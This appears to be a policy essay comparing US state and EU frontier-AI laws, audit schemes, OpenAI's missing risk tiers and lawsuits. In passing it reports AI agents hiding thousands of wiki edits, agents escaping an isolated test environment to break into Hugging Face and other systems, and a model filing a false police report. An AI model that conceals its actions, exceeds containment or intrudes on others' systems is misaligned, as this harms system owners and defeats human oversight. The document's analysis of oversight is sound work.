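| Law | Who receives developers' reports | Outside check of compliance | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, since January 2026 | California's Office of Emergency Services | None required | $1 million per violation |
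| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois act, from January 2027 | State officials, including the emergency management agency | Yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | AI Office | Independent evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

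Congress could override all three state laws. It has considered doing so, and Trump's Justice Department has a task force to challenge such laws in court.

### Should companies write the rules?

SB 53 makes developers follow standards they wrote themselves. Dean Ball, who co-wrote *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* and has since joined OpenAI, has argued that this is a strength. According to Gallagher's summary, Ball thinks AI is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should take the lead.

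Experience supports part of this argument. The computing threshold in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, was out of date within months. If legislators had written a particular safety test into SB 53, companies might have to keep running it long after it stopped revealing anything. Under the act as passed, a developer can replace an obsolete test and explain why.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, argues that officials may entrench bad rules if they act too early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that will help them write better rules later. That defence of the law holds only if companies disclose useful information and someone can verify it.

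Ball's argument is weaker on incentives. A company may know more than anyone else about its models and still have no reason to set itself demanding rules, especially when it could be sued for breaking any specific promise it makes. Anthropic's thin compliance framework, published alongside a more detailed voluntary policy, fits this incentive.

Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but points out that companies don't write their own accounting standards. In the United States, an expert nonprofit writes them under SEC oversight. AI has no equivalent arrangement, and accountants had decades to settle their methods.

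Legislators could still set some minimum requirements that don't depend on fast-moving science. They could require every framework to name the person who can stop a release, for example, or impose a waiting period before a weaker framework takes effect. SB 53 only requires developers to describe their governance practices.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz asked why the US Congress seemed to spend so little time supervising federal agencies. They said legislators can either act like a police patrol, searching a sample of an agency's work for problems, or set up fire alarms, giving citizens and interest groups ways to complain and stepping in when someone does. They argued that Congress seemed to neglect oversight only because it preferred alarms, which took less of its time and drew attention to problems that voters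 cared about.

Regulators face the same choice with companies. Watchdogs such as the Midas Project seem well placed to raise the alarm, since they already read every system card and a state agency may not have the staff to do so.

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to give anyone a way to report a critical safety incident. But the office must review only developers' reports and can ignore the public's. The definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers catastrophic harm, death or injury caused by theft of model weights or loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

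People rarely need a special channel to report a disaster that has killed someone. Outsiders are more likely to find near misses, such as the 15,000 edits that AI agents made to a German wiki. Nobody died, so that case would count only if officials decided that the agents' efforts to hide their activity showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

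Under SB 53, a missing safety assessment does not count as an incident. A watchdog that notices an assessment is missing can write to the attorney general, but the law doesn't require him to investigate or reply.

The act provides for little patrolling either. Developers send officials summaries of their internal risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Legislators considered making developers publish these assessments but dropped the idea, so watchdogs can't look for problems in them.

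McCubbins and Schwartz also assumed that people would notice when an agency harmed them. A farmer knows when a subsidy doesn't arrive, but the likely victims of an AI catastrophe can't tell that a developer skipped a test. Raising the alarm therefore falls to a few specialist groups, one of which had a single employee when OpenAI subpoenaed it.

### Rights for third parties

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving such groups far more power. They worried that regulators who repeatedly negotiate with a company in private may come to serve its interests. Under their proposal, called tripartism, a public-interest group would have access to all the regulator's information, a seat at the negotiations and the same power to sue as the regulator.

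American AI laws grant none of these rights. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from the state's public records law. California's attorney general can settle with a developer without consulting a watchdog. SB 53 lets some employees sue over retaliation, but outside groups cannot sue under it. New York's RAISE Act rules out private lawsuits.

The EU goes slightly further by letting a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. Companies that build products on another company's model can also file a complaint against its provider. These rights make it easier to report a problem, but they don't give anyone outside government a say in how regulators respond.

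Full tripartism would be risky for AI. A watchdog with access to the regulator's files would hold details of how to attack AI systems or steal their weights, and few nonprofits could protect those secrets from a foreign intelligence service. Ayres and Braithwaite also recognised that a company might capture the watchdog, and suggested letting rival groups compete for the role. Few groups working on AI have the expertise to compete, and many of those share donors. METR has something like the right to information at Anthropic, but the company granted it and can withdraw it.

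### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2021 proposal for government monitoring, suggest a different way to make up for the state's lack of expertise. In their proposed regulatory markets, the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate for some kind of accident. Private regulators compete to find good ways to achieve those outcomes, and every developer must hire one. The government licenses these regulators and can remove those whose clients fall short of the outcomes.

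On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), from 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to report on whether it has complied with the rules on safety frameworks. The auditor must also assess whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough power to carry it out. Outsiders could learn more about a company's governance from this assessment than from most system cards.

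Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that in Illinois the duty to have a framework begins on the same day as the audits. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits of compliance, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

Illinois officials will receive an audit report that the developer may have redacted to protect trade secrets or security. DLA Piper found no provision giving any state body an explicit right to see the full text. Brundage and colleagues had wanted regulators to see full reports in some cases.

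California passed two laws on auditors on 9 September. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which would assess AI risks. AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from checking whether companies' internal controls comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would create a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing.

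The first law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require developers to hire a verifier, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the scheme voluntary. California will therefore vet verifiers but leave hiring them optional, whereas Illinois will require developers to hire auditors but let them choose their own.

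SB 813 originally gave companies a much stronger reason to take part. A March 2025 draft would have shielded them from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a model certified by a private body, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). That protection would also have encouraged developers to seek the most lenient certifier. In the final law, an audit that follows an approved standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. This rule is safer, but it may not lead many companies to seek audits.

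The law also lets companies pay the verifiers who assess them, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. This condition addresses the most obvious conflict of interest but not the one in Gujarat, where auditors had reason to please the plants that might hire them again. The state agency can suspend a verifier whose conflicts impair its independence, but only if it detects them.

Other legislatures are considering similar schemes. Members of Congress have circulated a draft that would make large developers hire federally licensed verifiers. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study of verifiers and possible licences, due by 1 November 2026. The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 11636* (2026), introduced in July, would add outside verification to the RAISE Act.

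None of the enacted laws sets the outcomes that Hadfield and Clark's plan depends on. A government could set a target for something it can count, such as how often a company's agents enter other people's systems. It can't reward private regulators in the same way for preventing catastrophes, because years might pass without one even under a useless regulator.

The experts needed to run these schemes are also in demand elsewhere. After writing or advising on *Trust but Verify*, Ball moved to OpenAI, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic and Michael Chen to the Californian office that receives developers' reports. A licensing agency would have to recruit from the same small group.

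### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with three releases. The case shows that a watchdog can find a possible breach but have no power to pursue it.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May. According to OpenAI, the document explains how the company's practices align with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would give the model a tier from one to three for each risk.

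OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards mentioned the tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026). Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, stressed that OpenAI had chosen these rules itself.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fit the law. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older framework and rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that had caused much alarm that summer.

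This allegation is stronger than the one the Midas Project made in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can search a system card for a tier and see that it is missing. OpenAI responded to the February allegation by blaming ambiguous wording in its framework, Fortune reported at the time.

The legal question is harder because OpenAI could have assigned tiers without publishing them. SB 53 applies either way. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it appears to have broken its own framework. If it assigned them privately, the law would still have required it to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

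OpenAI could argue that its published cybersecurity rating provides the same information as a tier. That defence wouldn't work for loss of control if the system cards had nothing equivalent. OpenAI might also argue that harmful manipulation falls outside SB 53, since the act's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't specifically mention it. The EU's Code names the same four risks as OpenAI's framework, so the company may have included manipulation because of the Code.

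Only the attorney general can ask a court to impose a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. The act doesn't explain how to count violations, so three releases with four missing tiers each might count as three violations or twelve. Basu reports that in late September OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Even the maximum penalty for twelve violations, $12 million, would be less than 0.001% of that.

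The small penalty matters less when the duty is easy to perform. OpenAI could add four tiers to a system card in an afternoon if it had done the assessments, and it has good reason to avoid a court ruling that it broke a safety law. But such a small fine puts almost no extra pressure on a company to keep a promise that would cost it billions.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI two months later, on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without enough safeguards and monitoring.

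California's lawsuit against OpenAI is about the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, which were reason enough for a state to investigate, so the Midas Project's complaint may not have led to it. Derek Johnson's (2026) account of the lawsuit, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, mentions neither SB 53 nor the missing tiers.

Bonta also disputes parts of the public account of what happened. In his complaint, he objects that press coverage and OpenAI's own statements had evoked "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI. He calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. The emails that The New York Times described in September also suggest this, but Bonta will need the documents themselves to prove his case.

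He alleges that OpenAI has not handed over enough material, answering his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, an official with legal powers had received little more than a watchdog could find online. Unlike a watchdog, however, a judge can order a company to produce more.

Outside monitors may be more useful for explaining what the evidence means. Johnson reports that evaluators including METR have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. Testimony like this could help a court decide whether OpenAI's precautions were unusually poor or typical of the industry.

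### The nonprofits' lawsuit

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the case.

SB 53 gives private groups no right to sue, so the nonprofits sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They want a court order rather than damages.

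The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* draws heavily on journalism. It cites The New York Times on an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and ABC News on a false report that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police. Plaintiffs have to describe what a company did wrong before a court will order it to hand over internal documents, and without published investigations the Fund might have had little to describe.

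The nonprofits also cite Anthropic's amended prospectus, filed two days earlier, in which the company warned investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. They are using the warning as evidence that Anthropic knows its product is dangerous.

The nonprofits face serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that the practice cost them money or property, which is difficult when most of the feared harm is in the future. California's courts have accepted that an organisation can qualify by diverting its staff to deal with a problem, so the nonprofits may meet this requirement. They would then have to persuade a judge to restrain five of the world's most valuable companies because of a risk that experts can't measure.

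A narrower case may have a better chance. Duball reports that two of the legal groups behind the nonprofits' lawsuit had already filed a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that OpenAI violated California's law against unauthorised computer access. A court could decide that case without judging whether anyone should build advanced AI.

### Possible investigations in Europe

The European Commission may be the first regulator to use substantial powers against frontier developers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed break-ins by their agents. The Commission had reportedly asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*,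 2026).

The possible penalties are much larger than California's. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. If it earned that much every quarter, 3% of its annual turnover would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover these incidents because it exempts research. The exemption applies to testing before a model goes on the market but not to testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant to keep its agents in an isolated environment, but they ended up on another company's servers. The Commission may have to establish which kind of test that was before it can fine anyone.
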